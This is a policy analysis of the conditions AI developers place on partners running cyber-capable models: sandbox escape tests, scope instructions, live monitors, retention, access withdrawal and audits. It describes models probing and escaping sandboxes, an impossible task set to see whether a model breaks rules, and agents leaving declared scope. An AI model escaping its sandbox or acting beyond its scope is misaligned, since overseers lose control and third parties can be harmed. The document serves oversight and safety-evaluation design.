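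Some evaluations need internet access. If the model is unreleased, Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its declared scope. Anthropic gives no figure for "reliably", so much depends on its judgement in each case.

Before the evaluation, the tester should also have the model look for ways out of its own sandbox. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise closely, and the sandbox should have no internet connection and ideally sit inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends running this check at length because some evaluations involve thousands of runs. If each run had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape, ten trial runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but an evaluation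 of 2,000 runs would have an 86% chance of at least one escape. The check depends on the model trying its best and reporting honestly.

Testers should then confirm that the task is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. This is much harder when the task is to find unknown flaws in real software, which may not have any, than when it is a puzzle with a known answer. Anthropic deliberately makes an exception to this rule. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model would break the rules of the exercise. The exception is compatible with the rule as long as testers know the task is impossible and have first blocked access to outside systems.

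Every prompt should state the scope of the exercise, including the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Boundaries should be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open.

The last practice is live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. The monitor can be another model or a set of fixed rules, but it must be given the scope of the exercise. If a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Network activity may be the most useful of the three signals, because a connection to an outside address looks the same however the model justifies it. A simple rule could end any run that contacts an address not on the permitted list.

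Anthropic's internal monitor is stricter than the version for partners. It blocks a suspicious action before the tool call runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. The partner version could let the first harmful action through and stop only what follows, which would be too late if that action were publishing a malicious package.

### Who has to follow them

Anthropic wrote that it had "asked" testers to commit to "best practices", and most of the rules use the word "should". On 9 September, Anthropic described them as requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The later description is probably more accurate, though a few details, such as the second sandbox, are clearly only advice.

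| Who runs the model | Whether the August practices apply |
|---|---|
| **Outside organisations testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards** | Yes, and in full for cyber evaluations in their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents |
| **Anthropic, in its own cyber evaluations** | Yes, by its own choice |
| **Partners using the released Mythos 5** | Not as written, but Anthropic promised companion practices |
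| **Customers using models with ordinary safeguards, such as Fable 5** | No |

The exemption for ordinary customers makes sense for hacking, because the classifiers on public models block it. The gap for Mythos 5 partners is more serious because they also use a model without cyber safeguards, and some of them use it on live systems, where a mistake can harm people.

On 31 August Anthropic said it was developing companion practices for these partners and would share more soon. By early December it did not appear to have published any under that name. The nearest equivalent is the set of conditions in the Cyber Verification Program, whose two higher tiers require outbound network controls. The top tier also requires single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection, according to Anthropic. The program prohibits certain acts in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks and the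 mass destruction of data. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's help page, a firm that wants to run the model for clients must confirm six security commitments and name a company officer who signs off on them.

Neither version mentions sealed sandboxes, escape tests, a written scope in the prompt or a live monitor on the partner's side, but the earlier one refers to a separate article with more detailed security requirements. "Outbound network controls" could mean a short list of permitted addresses or an ordinary office firewall. Defense Access, the tier with no default limit on users, does not include even this condition.

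Anthropic could not copy the testers' rules exactly, because a penetration tester has to reach the client's live systems and could not do so from a closed sandbox. But a firewall could allow connections only to the client's addresses, and the rules on scope and live monitoring would stay almost the same.

### What OpenAI requires and what it advises

According to OpenAI, approval covers access to a model and little else. *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of its developer documentation, says that Trusted Access "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope".

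The firm requirements limit whose systems a customer may test and who may use the model. Customers may use Daybreak only on systems, accounts, networks or data that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Only the customer's own authorised team may use the model, and only for internal work. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* bans customer-facing and third-party use, including in security services that a company sells to others.

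Project-level controls help enforce this separation. Only an owner of the API organisation can enable Daybreak for a project, and the default project isn't eligible, which helps prevent software from being given access by accident. Organisations must also enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red. OpenAI warns that enabling Daybreak for a project does not make customer-facing use acceptable, because the setting does not identify whose request a customer's program is passing along.

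OpenAI's rules about the agent itself are closer to advice. It tells developers whose software can take sensitive security actions to check every proposed tool call against the approved scope before running it, deny unauthorised actions, and hold ambiguous or risky ones for a person. Developers should also set independent limits on files and network access, keep audit logs, and block actions whenever the reviewer is unavailable. In the onboarding guide, OpenAI also advises customers to start with a narrow task, name a person to review it, and keep people involved in important findings and repairs.

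This is good advice, and in places it goes further than Anthropic's practices for testers, which require a monitor but not a check before each action. But the guide does not make access depend on following it. The guide suggests that a new customer test the setup by having the model write a working exploit for a publicly known flaw, on a local machine only. A successful result shows that the reduced refusals are working, but the test doesn't check whether the agent's environment is closed.

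| Condition | Where it applies | Status | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No internet access by default** | Anthropic's outside testers | Required | The tester's own check |
| **Live monitor that ends a run** | Anthropic's outside testers | Required | The tester's own monitor |
| **Outbound network controls** | Anthropic's two higher tiers | Required | The organisation's attestation |
| **Authorised systems only** | All Daybreak users | Required | OpenAI's terms and its monitoring of requests |
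| **Requests from approved addresses** | GPT-6 Cyber through the API | Required by default | OpenAI's servers |
| **Tool-call review, network limits and audit logs** | Daybreak agents with sensitive tools | Advised | The customer's own software |

The companies can use their own servers to enforce conditions on accounts and requests, but they mostly rely on the partner to enforce conditions on the agent's surroundings. For example, a company can check that a request came from an approved network address, but this doesn't limit what the agent can reach from that network.

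### What a provider can see

A provider receives a partner's prompts, tool requests and tool results but cannot see the partner's network, so it can check only some of the August practices.

| Practice | What the provider might notice | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| **No internet access** | A tool result that contains a live web page | An open connection that the agent hasn't used |
| **Escape test** | Runs in which the model probes a sandbox | Whether the evaluation uses the same sandbox |
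| **Solvable task** | Repeated failures at one task | Whether a solution exists |
| **Scope as instructions** | The wording of the prompt | Whether the partner has permission to attack the targets |
| **Live monitoring** | Runs that end abruptly | Whether a monitor is running |

Attestation fills some of these gaps when a partner might otherwise ignore a rule, but it does much less about honest mistakes. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic or the company that built its tests could in good faith have signed a statement that the internet connection was closed.

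#### Logs and data retention

A provider that keeps records of a partner's requests can check them later for misuse. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period with Fable 5 in June, and its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives two reasons. Sophisticated misuse can consist of many small tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a provider that checks each exchange and deletes it at once may miss the pattern. Stolen customer credentials are also hard to detect without a record of normal use. Anthropic says that it automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it, and that the policy also applies when customers reach a covered model through another company's cloud.

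Thirty days of records is enough to catch a campaign like the one at AISI, but some incidents are discovered later than that. Anthropic searched records of its own evaluations and found an April incident in July and a January incident in August. A search limited to the previous 30 days would have missed both.

Retained requests also omit what happens between a tool call and its result. If an agent starts a program that keeps contacting outside servers overnight, the provider may see only the command that started it. The partner's firewall logs would show the connections to those servers.

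#### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Many customers objected to letting Anthropic keep their data. In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which monitors for safety without retaining prompts and outputs (Willing 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Anthropic followed within weeks with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

Under Anthropic's system, customers can store their activity data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate, and Anthropic says its employees do not need to review anything. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for Mythos and Fable, said in an interview reported in Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos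 and Fable model use* that the company would also get an alert but could not access the related data. An early version of the system reached business customers in November.

This works well when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose login has been stolen, because the bank wants to know and its own staff are best placed to find out what happened. It works less well when the customer has broken the conditions of access, because the warning then goes to the organisation that caused the problem. A careless customer may be grateful for the warning, but a dishonest one could invent an innocent explanation, and Anthropic would have the alert but no transcript to check it against.

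The system is also designed mainly to detect misuse. If an honest partner's agent moves from the client's network into a neighbour's, it might trigger a warning, but the traffic could look much like the authorised test that preceded it. A monitor can tell the two apart only if it has the test's scope, which is why Anthropic requires testers to provide it. A provider could extend that requirement to all penetration testing and have partners file a list of permitted targets with each job.

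#### Withdrawing access

OpenAI's systems look for suspicious cyber activity and can temporarily revoke access when that activity passes certain thresholds. If the customer's software gives each end user a unique identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can contact support to have access restored before a seven-day period ends. For organisations with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests.

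Withdrawing a customer's access stops the model from producing anything more for them, which will usually stop the agent too. It doesn't stop programs the agent has already started on the customer's machines or undo what the agent has sent elsewhere. Suspending a whole organisation can also cause harm, since a hospital's security team, for example, could lose the model during a cyberattack.

#### Audits

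The two companies' help pages for their vetted programmes describe applications, attestations and automated monitoring. They do not mention site visits or technical audits, which could be used to inspect the partner's sandbox, though the full contracts may require such checks.

Outside assessors have recently gained more access to developers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, from 15 October, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR can examine what Anthropic requires of its partners and how well its monitors work, but it has no access to customer data, so it would struggle to check what a particular customer's agents have done.

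Access of this kind is also uneven. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need the company's approval before they publish. Reuters reports that experts are concerned that the companies choose their own reviewers. The same concern would apply to a partner that chose its own auditor, though even an auditor biased toward the partner would probably notice an open internet connection.

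### Objections to strict conditions

#### Realism

AISI connected its agents to the internet partly because closed sandboxes make tests less realistic. The August practices partly address this problem by allowing exceptions where the tester can stop a run in time. Many tests don't need an exception, since a simulated corporate network can contain everything an agent is supposed to attack. For the others, whether an open connection is justified depends on how well the monitor works.

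Clear instructions may make tests less realistic in another way. A prompt that lists every permitted target tests whether a model obeys a good description of its limits, but many customers will write a worse description or none at all. Anthropic learned how its models behave in that situation only because its test prompts stated no scope. Testers still need to study badly specified tasks. They can do so safely on a simulated internet, though it is uncertain how far the results carry over to the real one.

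#### Confidentiality

Monitoring can expose a partner's most sensitive work. A penetration tester's prompts may describe flaws that a client hasn't yet repaired, so 30 days of stored prompts would be worth stealing. Companies in regulated industries told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Moving the data to the customer's own cloud and letting the customer's staff review warnings addresses most of these concerns, but makes it harder for Anthropic to investigate.

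Exempting a customer from data retention seems acceptable for a bank using a model with ordinary safeguards, but it is harder to justify for a firm that runs Mythos with most cyber filters off. Anthropic has taken a middle position. Existing exemptions cover internal work, but anyone who builds a defensive product for customers under the Cyber Verification Program must leave retention on.

#### Excluding useful testers

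A hardened sandbox, a lengthy escape test and a live monitor all require money and skilled staff. A government institute can probably afford them, but a small university group with a good idea may not. Developers could reduce the burden by providing a ready-made test environment, which would also let them verify the network settings directly. But testers would then depend on the company they are assessing for their equipment and records, which may not matter much for a test of hacking skill but matters more when they want to learn whether the developer's own safeguards work.

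### The UK's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1

AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release around the start of September. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models. eWeek reports that people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the decision caused concern in the British government and at AISI.

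Neither side gave a reason in its reported comments. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Neither side has said that their relationship is over, or whether AISI would get the model later.

There are two possible explanations for why AISI did not test Mythos 5.1, though neither is confirmed. The first is that the model was available only to selected US organisations at launch. But Mythos 5 had also been restricted to US organisations, as eWeek points out, and AISI was still allowed to test it. The second is that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models in August, just before the release, which may have left AISI little time to meet the new conditions. That would not explain why AISI could not run other kinds of test.

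Whatever the reason for the exclusion, it means that any flaws the institute finds will be found when customers are already using the model. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and data on its classifiers, and had used their findings to change its defences. Anthropic's evidence that Mythos 5.1 behaves better than Mythos 5 also came from its own simulations, and the institute, whose tests had exposed the older model's behaviour, could not check that result before release.
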